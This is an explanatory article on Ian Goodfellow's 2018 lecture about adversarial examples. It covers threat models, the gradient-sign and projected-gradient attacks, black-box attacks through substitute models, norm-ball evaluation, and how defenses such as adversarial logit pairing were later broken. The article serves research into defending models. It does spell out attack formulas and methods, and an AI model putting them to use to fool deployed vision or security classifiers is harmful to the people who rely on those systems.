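# Ian Goodfellow's 2018 overview of adversarial example research, "Defense Against the Dark Arts"

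## What was the talk, and what did Goodfellow mean by an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input, such as an altered photograph, that an attacker has designed to cause a machine learning system to make a mistake. Research on such inputs grew quickly in the 2010s, and Ian Goodfellow took part in it from early on. On 24 May 2018 he gave a keynote lecture in San Francisco that surveyed the attacks, the defenses and the work he thought should come next. He submitted the written version, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), to the preprint server arXiv on 11 June. It consists of 35 slides printed as figures, most with commentary in the caption, and its only continuous text is a two-sentence abstract.

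Goodfellow gave the talk at the first Deep Learning and Security Workshop, which ran alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, an academic conference on computer security. IEEE's *1st Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2018) lists three keynotes. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, opened the morning, Goodfellow spoke after lunch, and David Evans of the University of Virginia closed the day with a talk that questioned the term "adversarial examples." Much of the workshop was about using deep learning for security work, such as spotting malware or phishing, but the best paper, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, attacked a speech-to-text system.

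Goodfellow was then a staff research scientist at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, where he led a team on adversarial techniques. His biography on ACM's *Adversarial Machine Learning with Ian Goodfellow* credits him with the first defenses against adversarial examples and with inventing generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce realistic data by competing with another. He was also the lead author of a standard textbook, *Deep Learning*. According to 9to5Google's *Apple ML exec that left over in-person work policy joining Alphabet’s DeepMind* (2022), he had left Google in March 2016, spent a year at OpenAI and returned, then moved to Apple in March 2019 and to DeepMind in 2022.

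### Classifiers and the i.i.d. assumptions

Most of the lecture is about classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a list of classes, such as "cat" or "airplane" for a picture. Programmers don't write the rules for telling the classes apart by hand. As Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot explain in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, the programmer defines a model, a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a learning algorithm sets those parameters by analyzing a training set, a dataset of inputs paired with the right outputs. Google's image classifier Inception learned from millions of labeled images. Developers measure how well a model has learned by counting its correct answers on a test set, a second collection of inputs that it has not seen.

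A good test score is informative about future inputs only if those inputs resemble the test set. Machine learning researchers usually assume that they do by treating examples as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that every training and test example comes from the same probability distribution D and no draw affects any other. The true error rate of a classifier f is then the probability that f(x) differs from the correct label y when the pair (x, y) is drawn from D. The share of mistakes on the test set estimates this rate, so a classifier that errs on 1% of a large test set should err on about 1% of later inputs, provided that D stays the same.

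Goodfellow organizes the security problem around two ways an attacker can depart from D. First, the attacker can choose unusual inputs, so the inputs need not be identically distributed. Goodfellow's example is a stop sign that Kevin Eykholt and colleagues altered in 2017 so that a vision model would misread it. Second, the inputs need not be independent. An attacker who has found one mistake can send the same input every time, which Goodfellow calls a "test set attack". The 1% error rate then gives no protection, because repeating a single error can raise the rate the system's owner experiences to 100%.

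### Why interest began around 2013

Goodfellow says researchers took so long to worry about deliberately caused mistakes because classifiers used to make too many ordinary ones for mistakes to be interesting. Until about 2013, machine learning was difficult even under i.i.d. conditions, and a wrong answer on a strange input surprised nobody. Then models began to match human scores on several benchmarks, including recognizing objects and faces, reading street addresses and solving CAPTCHAs (the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots). Once a model was right nearly all the time, researchers had reason to explain an error that someone could produce at will.

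Goodfellow qualified the phrase "human-level". People do poorly on some parts of these benchmarks. For example, one of the thousand classes in ImageNet, the standard image-recognition collection, is the dhole, a wild dog that few people could name. Benchmark pictures also tend to be tidier than the ones people take with their phones. The comparison therefore favors the models, and shows only that they had become impressive on familiar kinds of data. Goodfellow and Papernot (2016) had written more bluntly in *Breaking things is easy* that machine learning now works, but a trivial adversary can easily break it. That was the first post on a blog accompanying CleverHans, their open-source library for testing models against attacks. The library is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. Goodfellow ended his lecture with the horse's story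 to illustrate how an algorithm can get the right answer for the wrong reason.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), including Goodfellow, caught the attention of deep learning researchers with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly and searched for a small change that would increase the network's error as much as possible. The search used the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the error. A change that a person could hardly see was enough to make the network misclassify the image. In the example on Goodfellow's slide, the network labelled a school bus as an ostrich. The same changes also misled a second network trained on different data, which ruled out the idea that each network just had its own random blind spots.

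Battista Biggio and colleagues published gradient-based attacks in 2013, before Szegedy's group published its finding. Goodfellow describes the two lines of work as concurrent, and says his own first written record of Szegedy's finding is a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio. Carlini (2018), in *On the (In-)Security of Machine Learning*, also cites both papers when he introduces the phenomenon. Research on attacks against machine learning is older than either paper. The timeline in Goodfellow's *Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2017), a workshop talk he gave five months before this one, starts in 2004 with an attack by Dalvi and colleagues on a spam filter. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) is subtitled "Ten Years After the Rise of Adversarial Machine Learning", which puts the beginning at about 2007. The year 2013 is therefore best read as the date when deep learning researchers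 noticed a problem that people defending spam filters had already faced for some time.

### Other attacks on a learning system

Goodfellow narrows the subject by comparing it with other attacks. He draws machine learning as a pipeline in which each stage has its own weakness. A learning algorithm takes training data X and produces parameters θ, which the model then uses to turn a test input x into an output ŷ.

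- In training set poisoning, the attacker tampers with X so that the model learns the wrong behavior.
- An attacker who can study θ may be able to recover private information from the training data. Researchers had shown this for social security numbers in the training text of a language model.
- In model theft, the attacker sends many inputs x, records the outputs ŷ and trains a copy of the model on them.

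Adversarial examples enter at the last stage, after the model has finished learning. The attacker controls only the input and does not change the model's parameters. One category of attack can still help with another, since an attacker who steals a copy of the model can practice on it and make better adversarial examples.

### The definition

By 2018 the term "adversarial example" had no agreed meaning. Goodfellow, who had coined it while helping to write the Szegedy paper, felt "somewhat within my rights to push a definition". He preferred the one in *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a post he had written at OpenAI with five co-authors. The post also presented adversarial examples as a concrete AI safety problem that researchers could work on in the short term. It defined an adversarial example as any input "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause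 the model to make a mistake". Goodfellow drew three consequences from this definition.

The first is that the attacker does not have to start from a clean image and change it slightly. Goodfellow's example was a phone photograph he had taken of an apple in a mesh bag. A state-of-the-art vision model tagged it only as "material". His family were not certain what it was, but they could tell it was fruit, and their best guess was an apple. When he blurred the picture, the model labeled it "still life photography", so it could recognize this general kind of picture, and the mesh had caused the failure. Although nobody had computed a perturbation or changed any pixels in the original, Goodfellow argued that the photograph still counts as an adversarial example because he had deliberately looked for a strange setting that would fool the model.

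Goodfellow's definition has an odd result, which he did not discuss. Whether an image is adversarial depends on the sender's intention, so nobody can settle the question by inspecting the image. Earlier in the lecture, he had used the apple picture to show that models fail on natural but unusual data, the sort of picture any user might take. If a shopper had sent the identical file, the failure would have been an ordinary error. This definition seems right to me for security, since a system that fails on the picture fails whoever sends it, but it means that "adversarial" describes a situation more than a type of image.

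Second, a mistake is a departure from correct behavior, which human perception only approximates. In object recognition, human labelers may be the best approximation available. But people fall for optical illusions, and Goodfellow hoped for machines that would be harder to fool than a person. On this view, a machine deceived by a picture has made a mistake even if the picture also deceives people.

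The third consequence is that an input can count as an adversarial example even if the attack fails. Measuring error rates depends on this. Suppose an attacker prepares 1,000 inputs and the model gets 400 of them wrong. Researchers want to report an error rate of 40% and compare it with another model's. If only successful attacks counted as adversarial examples, the other 600 inputs would drop out of the total, and every model's error rate would be 100% by definition.

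### The narrower usage, and Evans's objections

Goodfellow was arguing partly against his own earlier papers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had defined adversarial examples by "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" of items from the dataset that lead to a confident wrong answer. This definition required both a small change and a successful attack. The abstract of *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2017), which he co-wrote, described adversarial examples only as malicious inputs "designed to fool" a model. Other researchers' definitions differed in the same way. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in a survey titled *Adversarial Examples*, described the inputs as "imperceptible to human", while Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in another survey titled *Adversarial Examples*, described them as "inputs intentionally crafted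 to fool machine learning models".

Three hours after Goodfellow began, Evans took up the same question in a talk titled *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* The slides (Evans, 2018) quote Goodfellow's sentence from "earlier today" and then give two more formal definitions. Both specify when a variant x′ of an existing input x, called the seed, is an adversarial example.

The definition Evans called "Biggio" has two conditions. The classifier must give the variant x′ the class t that the attacker wants, f(x′) = t, and the distance between x′ and the seed x must not exceed a threshold ε. His "oracle" definition keeps the first condition but replaces the second with a requirement that x′ preserve the behavior that matters, B(x′) = B(x), where B is some source of truth outside the classifier. The variant may otherwise look nothing like the seed.

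Malware shows why he wanted the second version. Evans's group took 500 malicious PDF files and mutated them at random, deleting parts or inserting pieces of harmless files. They opened the variants in a vulnerable copy of Adobe Reader on a virtual machine to check that the files still did damage, and kept those the classifier rated least malicious. A single type of insertion was enough to get 162 of the 500 past the classifier. The attacker needs the file to work and the classifier to pass it, and does not care how many bytes have changed.

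Evans had three complaints about the distance-based definition. First, every model with boundaries between its classes has adversarial examples in this sense, because somewhere a tiny step must change the answer. (He added that the usual two-dimensional drawings, with only a few points near a boundary, are misleading because in thousands of dimensions every sample lies close to one.) Second, the limit on distance is a very unnatural restriction on what an adversary can do. Third, the definition treats all adversarial examples as equal, although his own figures showed that some take far more queries to find than others. When an attack could only query the model, it needed fewer than 14,000 queries for each of the five easiest airplane pictures to be classified as a "frog", but it had still not succeeded on other images after 256,000.

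Goodfellow worried more that researchers would base their attacks on a definition, then build defenses that work only against one version of the attack. By his rough count, six of the workshop's 21 accepted papers used the distance-based definition and three used the oracle one. The rest either covered other topics or had no version online for him to check.

Both Evans and Goodfellow rejected the idea that a small change defines an adversarial example. They differed over the seed, which Goodfellow's apple example does not have, and over how to judge correctness. Evans's slides name human perception as the oracle for images, but Goodfellow refused to let it define correctness. Two months later, Goodfellow and his co-authors made the shared objection more sharply in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). They wrote that it was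 unclear why errors on slightly altered images should be a different kind of security problem from other errors, or from attacker-made inputs that have no clean original.

Goodfellow nevertheless accepted that the narrow usage had a practical reason. Counting mistakes on arbitrary inputs requires a correct label for each one, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If the attacker may only make small changes to an image whose label is already known, the old label still applies and a computer can do the scoring.

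## How did he describe the contest between attacker and defender?

Goodfellow argued that anyone studying these attacks has to define a game, with a set of permitted actions and a cost function for each side. The defender usually names a class for the input, but in some versions can also report a confidence or refuse to classify an input that looks manipulated. The attacker can supply any input the rules allow. The defender's cost is usually an error rate. It should measure how well the system performs, so it differs from the training loss, which developers choose partly because it is easy to differentiate.

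Goodfellow pointed out that the attacker may profit only from particular mistakes by the defender. The game is therefore not always minimax, although people often assume it is. In a minimax game, the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. A targeted attacker wants one specific wrong answer, unlike an untargeted attacker, who wants any wrong answer. For example, someone trying to get past a face recognition system into a secure building needs it to mistake them for a person who is allowed in, and gains nothing if it mistakes them for another stranger.

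In security research, a threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide that Goodfellow co-wrote nine months after the talk, gives a scientific reason for writing one down. Without it, a claim that a defense works is either impossible to refute or trivially easy, because an attacker with no limits could alter the network's weights.

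### How much the attacker knows

An attacker has full access to the model in a white-box setting and no information about it in a strict black-box setting. Most cases fall somewhere in between, and Goodfellow titled his slide on them "Fifty Shades of Gray Box Attacks". The attacker may know only the model's task, or may also know the learning algorithm, the network's architecture or its learned parameters. Some attackers can send test inputs and see the model's output, which may be just a class or may include the probabilities. Goodfellow complained that researchers used "black box" for many of these situations, and asked them to state exactly how much access they had assumed.

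The complaint was still valid five years later. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found widely differing assumptions about the attacker. (David Evans, who had closed the 2018 workshop, was a co-author.) They sorted the attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, how much each answer reveals, and the amount and quality of data the attacker starts with. The differences affected the results, because some papers had compared a new attack with older ones that worked under tighter restrictions. When Suya's team gave one of the older attacks the same access as the newer attack, the newer attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

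Carlini and colleagues recommended testing a defense on the assumption that the attacker knows how it works. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, and assume that everyone knows the algorithm but not the key. A defense can also have secrets, provided that the defender can easily replace them and the attacker cannot work them out by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each input qualifies, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

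### Who moves first

Goodfellow thought the difficulty of the game depended largely on who moved first. If the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can train on the resulting inputs or design a filter to remove the changes. The defender usually wins this version, and Goodfellow found it little more interesting than ordinary dataset augmentation, which adds altered copies of images to a training set.

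His example was the text CAPTCHA, where the defender, rather than the attacker, tries to fool a neural network. The defender has to publish the distorted text first, so an attacker can collect samples and train a network to read them. Researchers had broken text CAPTCHAs by 2013.

If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished model and design an attack to beat it. Goodfellow called this version "extremely difficult" and said it was the main reason the problem remained unsolved. He added that research on white-box attacks implicitly studies this version, even when it doesn't specify an order, because the attacker needs an existing model to inspect.

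Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender-first game as a single formula:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L for its loss on an input x with correct label y, E for the average over the data, and S for the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The defender chooses θ, then the attacker picks the allowed δ that maximizes the loss on each input. If the attacker chose first, the defender could choose θ in response and would do at least as well. The formula describes a minimax game, so it doesn't cover the intruder at the secure building, who cares about only one kind of error.

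In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out that the defender who moves first also has to make the model give good answers on every possible input, although machine learning normally works well on only a tiny share of them. Researchers also lacked the mathematical tools to describe the solutions to the attacker's search problem, which made it hard to prove that a defense ruled out any attacks. In cryptography, the defender seems to have the advantage, since under reasonable assumptions a sender can reliably keep a message secret. Nobody knew whether defenders in machine learning could gain a similar advantage.

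### How an attack finds its input

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient, which Szegedy's group had used in a slow search for damaging changes. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the model's loss, ∇ₓ J is its gradient with respect to the input x, and η is the change the attacker adds to x. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, up or down, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by ε, the maximum change allowed.

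A linear model shows why such small changes can have a large effect. The model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, the average absolute weight is 0.1, and the attacker may change each input by 0.01. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. Each change adds 0.001 to the score on average, so all 10,000 together add 10. With more inputs, the total would be larger even though each input still changed by only 0.01. Random changes have much less effect because they mostly cancel out. If every weight had a size of exactly 0.1 and the attacker chose each direction by tossing a coin, the score would typically move by only about 0.1.

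The method also worked on deep networks. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues let each pixel change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the images. A deep network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. The sum above is correct for a linear model, but later measurements indicate that it can't be the whole explanation for a deep network. Many networks apply a different linear formula in each region of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that clean images and their fast gradient sign versions lie in different regions, and that the attack direction crosses more borders between regions than a random direction does.

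If the network is not linear, its gradient changes along the way, and one large step may go wrong. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The attacker usually starts from a random point within the permitted distance ε of the original image and moves every pixel by a small amount α. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. The attacker repeats the move and the projection, often from several starting points, and keeps the most damaging result.

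Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended in different places but reached very similar losses. The team therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, so a model that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. The experiment couldn't rule out rare points with much higher loss that PGD had missed. The conjecture also doesn't cover attackers who don't need the model's gradient, a gap that mattered for defenses that only hid the gradient. Even so, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

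### Attacking a model through a substitute

A black-box attacker cannot compute the target's gradient, but can compute the gradient of another model and hope that the attack transfers. Goodfellow illustrated transfer with two linear classifiers trained on different sets of images to distinguish 3s from 7s. The classifiers learned similar weights. Because the signs of the weights determine the fast gradient sign attack on a linear classifier, an attack on one is likely to work on the other.

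Attacks can also transfer between different kinds of algorithm, though not reliably. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, made adversarial examples for several kinds of digit classifier and tried them on the others. A decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests, misclassified between 47% and 89% of the examples, depending on which model they were made for. A deep network misclassified between 0.8% and 38%. These rates are not strictly comparable, because the changes made to fool the decision tree were only about a tenth as large as most of the others.

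An attacker who can query the target can improve the odds of success by training a substitute to imitate it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) started with a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit, and had the target label them. They trained a substitute on those labels and found the directions in which the substitute's output changed most. They then moved the inputs in those directions to create new images for the target to label. After several rounds, the substitute's boundaries between classes approximated the target's, and the team attacked the substitute with ordinary gradient methods.

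A classifier hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images. The same strategy produced error rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. The researchers had set up these models in their own accounts, so they did not attack a product that anyone relied on. Their results showed that an attacker can fool a model after seeing only the labels it assigns. For Goodfellow, the advantage of this approach was that an attacker could improve the success rate with effort, whereas an attacker who trains a model on unrelated data depends partly on luck.

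An attacker who can't query the target can instead look for an input that fools several substitutes at once. Goodfellow's slide on this reproduces a table from *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016). In his caption, he says that examples which fooled five substitute models had a 100% chance of fooling the target. The original paper gives different figures. Liu's team had five image classifiers in total, and they held out each one in turn, built attacks on the other four, and counted how many of 100 attacked images the held-out classifier still got right.

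| Held-out classifier | Accuracy on the attacked images |
|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 2% |
| GoogLeNet | 5% |
| VGG-16 | 6% |

There were four substitutes, and the success rate ranged from 94% to 100%. The other entries in the table are all zeros, but they are for classifiers that the attackers had used to build the images.

Goodfellow's broader point holds, since attacks built on a single network left the others with accuracies of 5% to 39%. But the changes were fairly large, typically about 17 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. When Liu and colleagues kept the changes below 2, the attacks transferred poorly. Targeted attacks were also much harder. With one substitute network, another network gave the attacker's chosen label at most 4% of the time. Using four substitutes raised the rate on the held-out network to between 11% and 46%. The intruder at the secure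 building would therefore have had much worse odds than the table suggests.

Later results vary with the target. In one test in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), attacks built on four substitute models succeeded about 78% of the time against two convolutional networks, the type Liu's team had used, but only 30% to 34% of the time against two vision transformers, which have a different architecture. Adding more substitutes helps. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reported success rates above 90% even on proprietary models such as GPT-4o.

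### The norm ball as a toy game

In most of these experiments the attacker had to stay within a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a clean image. Goodfellow thought the ball's purpose was to give researchers an easy way to label inputs, since every point in it takes the label of the clean image at its center. He therefore wanted ε to be as large as possible without changing the correct class, so that the test covers more of the input space. He called it a misconception that the changes had to be imperceptible. Many researchers did see the limit as a way to keep changes hard to notice. Mądry and colleagues, for example, said they chose the permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity.

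He called the result a toy game and compared it to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is simple to work with. The game was useful for basic research because its rules were clear and the defender found it extremely hard to win. But he did not think it represented a real security problem, since a real attacker has no reason to stay inside the ball. Carlini and colleagues later defended the game by arguing that a model that fails even this test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones.

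The shape of the ball depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. L0 counts the pixels that changed, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, and L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. Goodfellow compared them on MNIST. He added random noise to a 4, which remained readable, and measured the size of the noise. He then found the closest pair of images showing different digits. (He left out the 1s, because many of them look like 7s.)

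| Norm | Noise that leaves the 4 readable | Closest pair of different digits |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 784 | 63 |
| L1 | 116.0 | 19.9 |
| L2 | 4.8 | 2.83 |
| L-infinity | 0.3 | 0.76 |

In L2, the noisy 4 is 4.8 away from the original, while one of the 4s in the dataset is only 2.83 away from a 9. A ball large enough to include the noise could therefore also include a different digit, and copying the label to everything in the ball would mislabel that digit. But in L-infinity, the noise has a size of 0.3 and the nearest different digit is 0.76 away, so balls of radius 0.3 around the two images don't overlap.

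L-infinity works better here because changing one digit into another usually means drawing or erasing a few strokes, which changes some pixels almost completely. A limit of 0.3 per pixel prevents that but still allows a small change to every pixel. If all 784 pixels change by 0.3, the L2 distance is 8.4, about three times the distance between the closest 4 and 9.

Other measurements support Goodfellow's figure for the gap between digits. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found a minimum L-infinity distance of 0.737 between different digits in the MNIST training set. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives 0.88 for a sample of 10,000 digits, and an L2 distance of 3.03.

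The example is narrow, and Goodfellow said that L0 and L1 could do better in other cases. He mainly wanted to discourage the use of L2. His case for L-infinity applied mostly to recognizing objects in images. For malware, he favored changes that preserve the code's function, much as Evans did.

The example also doesn't show that every image within 0.3 keeps its label. Random noise isn't designed to change a digit, and the distances between images in a dataset don't account for images outside it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that would make people see a different digit. They counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the human judges chose the same new label. Within an L-infinity distance of 0.3, an automated method succeeded on 21% of the digits and a researcher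 editing pixels by hand on 26%. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%.

A better distance measure would not easily solve this. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classification itself. Anyone who had such a measure could classify a new image perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest labeled image.

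The labeling errors also distort the scores. Tramèr's team tested a classifier that was proven to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set under any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with the human judges only 12% of the time on the digits that the researcher had edited by hand within that limit. These digits keep their old labels in the game, so the classifier scores better by ignoring a change that people can see.

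## Why did he think defenses had stalled, and was he right?

By 2018 researchers had proposed many defenses, and Goodfellow sorted them into six grades by how they failed. The grades range from methods that do nothing against adversarial examples, at the bottom, to methods that work only against the kind of attacker their designers had in mind, at the top.

### Six grades of failure

Dropout had no effect as a defense. It switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them, and it improves accuracy on ordinary test images. Many of the networks in the first papers on adversarial examples used dropout, and the attacks still worked on them.

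Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, helps but costs too much. Smaller weights limit how far an attacker can move a model's scores, and Goodfellow reported that a large enough penalty does eventually make a model robust. By then its accuracy on clean images has become relatively bad. (How bad depends on the task.)

Several researchers had suggested that a classifier should look at part of an image, much as the eye's fovea does, because cropping sometimes spoils changes that an attacker computed for the full picture. This defense stops working once the attacker knows about it, because the attacker can then look for changes that survive cropping. If the defense picks its crops at random, the attacker can search for one change that works across many of them.

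Early adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacks generated during training, failed against stronger attack algorithms. In 2014, Goodfellow and his co-authors used the one-step fast gradient sign method because it was quick enough to run throughout training. The resulting model resisted that attack but not attacks that used more computation. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported that all previous defenses on ImageNet had error rates of about 99% against strong attacks with many steps.

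Some defenses stopped several adaptive attacks but left the model vulnerable to others. The usual cause was gradient masking, where the defense removes the gradient an attacker would use but doesn't correct the model's errors. Goodfellow's example was defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015. It trains a second network to reproduce the class probabilities of a first. The second network's outputs can end up so close to 0 or 1 that small changes to the input barely affect them, so the gradient almost disappears and attacks that follow it make little progress. Carlini and Wagner broke the defense in 2016. An attacker can also get around masking by attacking a substitute model or choosing a different loss function. Goodfellow still thought many of these broken defenses were useful contributions, because they led researchers to develop better attacks.

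The best defenses held up, but only within one threat model, the L-infinity ball. Mądry's group had trained an MNIST classifier against PGD, the many-step attack, and it had withstood several months of public scrutiny. Other researchers broke it by switching to an L1 limit. Another group used a generative network to produce images that looked unaltered to people but that the model misclassified.

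Certified defenses have the same limit. They come with a proof that no change within a stated norm ball alters the model's answer, but the proof doesn't cover changes outside that ball. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that the proofs also cover only the images that someone has checked. The guarantees were small in 2018 and 2019, and the best uncertified defenses seemed to be far more robust, although nobody could prove it.

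### Training on the test

Goodfellow had hoped that a simple method, perhaps Bayesian neural networks, would solve the problem. It would do well both inside the norm ball, where researchers could measure it, and on inputs that were hard to label. Instead, the best results came from optimizing the benchmark score directly, and the gains did not carry over outside the ball.

Adversarial training with PGD shows what he meant. Mądry's min-max formula for the game also serves as the training objective, with PGD approximating the worst δ for each image. Kannan and her co-authors got better results by adding the loss on the clean image:

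min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) + L(θ, x, y) ]

They called this mixed-minibatch PGD, or M-PGD. In either version, S is the same norm ball that researchers later use to test the model. Certified defenses similarly trained a network so that the proof about its ball would succeed. Neither method trains the model to behave well outside the ball.

### Adversarial logit pairing

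The defense that Goodfellow presented as the state of the art was his own group's. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) starts from adversarial training and adds a penalty when the model gives different logits, or raw class scores, to an image and its attacked version. For a batch M of m images, the loss is

J(M, θ) + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ D( f(xᵢ; θ), f(x̃ᵢ; θ) )

J is the usual adversarial training loss, f gives the logits, x̃ᵢ is the attacked version of image xᵢ, D measures the difference between the two sets of logits, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the model that an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. Kannan and colleagues also wanted the model to learn that the altered picture is more similar to its original than to pictures of other cats.

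They also tried two methods that need less computation because they don't use attacks during training. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalizes large logits. The team used each method with random noise added to the training images. In their MNIST test, logit squeezing kept 86.4% accuracy under white-box attack, not far below the 93.2% for M-PGD.

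The main claim concerned ImageNet, where nobody had yet made adversarial training with PGD work. Training took about six days on more than 50 graphics processors. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 16/255 of its range, took at most 10 steps, and aimed for a specific wrong class. Untargeted attacks on ImageNet often only swap two similar breeds of dog. Under the most damaging attack the team tried, an undefended model was right 0.7% of the time, a model trained with M-PGD 3.9%, and one trained with ALP 27.9%. The team noted that they had no proof of ALP's robustness, that someone might develop an attack against it, and that it wasn't enough to secure a real system.

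### When is a defense worth its cost?

ALP lowered accuracy on clean images, so Goodfellow asked how often attacks would have to occur before it was worth using. Suppose that a share p of the inputs are attacks and that every error costs the same. A model with clean accuracy C and adversarial accuracy A is then right on a share (1 − p)C + pA of its inputs. If a defense loses c points of clean accuracy and gains g points of adversarial accuracy, it comes out ahead when pg is greater than (1 − p)c, which means

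p > c / (c + g)

Goodfellow put the threshold for ALP at about 7.1%. The published accuracies give g = 27.9 − 0.7 = 27.2 points, so his threshold implies that ALP lowered clean accuracy by about 2.1 points. M-PGD was more accurate than ALP on clean images, but at every share of attacks, either ALP or the undefended model did better.

The threshold changes if some errors matter more than others. If a mistake on an attacked input were ten times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, g would be multiplied by ten and the threshold would fall below 1%. Goodfellow also noted that a more vulnerable model may attract more attacks, but the calculation uses the same p for both models.

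The calculation also depends heavily on g, which is hard to measure. Goodfellow warned that adversarial accuracy is usually an upper bound, because researchers test against particular attacks and a stronger one could lower it further. If ALP's gain were only 3 points, attacks would have to make up about 41% of the inputs for ALP to break even. If the gain were zero, ALP would be worse than no defense unless every input were an attack.

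### How the claim fell

Two months after the talk, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested an ImageNet model that the ALP team had released. Using the team's evaluation code, they found that raising PGD steps from 20 to 100 significantly lowered the accuracy. They then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps, with the same limit of 16/255. The model was right 0.6% of the time, and the attacker got the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. An undefended network also scored close to zero, so g had almost disappeared for this model, which removed the reason to use it.

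The ALP team acknowledged the result but replied that different, unreleased models had produced the figures in their paper. Engstrom and colleagues therefore did not directly disprove the 27.9% figure. However, readers could check only the released models, and the one Engstrom and colleagues tested had failed.

Engstrom's team also examined how the loss changed around individual images. ALP sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the original image. PGD needed more steps to find misclassified inputs, but they still existed. Goodfellow had put ALP among the defenses that fail only outside their threat model, but the released model belonged lower on his scale, with the defenses that only make the attacker's search harder.

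Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, published a broader test in October. They noted that the model Engstrom's team had broken used ALP without adversarial training, whereas the ALP paper mainly recommended combining the two. They therefore trained their own models in several ways and attacked them with PGD at its usual settings (40 steps from one starting point), then with 200 larger steps from each of 10,000 starting points. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3 per pixel, the accuracies were:

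| Training method | Usual PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| ALP without adversarial training | 96.0% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training, half clean images | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| The same, with ALP | 97.2% | 89.9% |
| Adversarial training, attacked images only | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| The same, with ALP | 96.6% | 85.7% |

The two methods that needed little compute had almost no real robustness. For some images, PGD succeeded from only a few of the 10,000 starting points, so an evaluation that used one starting point could easily miss the error. A common check for gradient masking is to run an attack that doesn't use the model's gradient directly, but this didn't reveal the full problem either, because it left logit squeezing with 54.1% accuracy.

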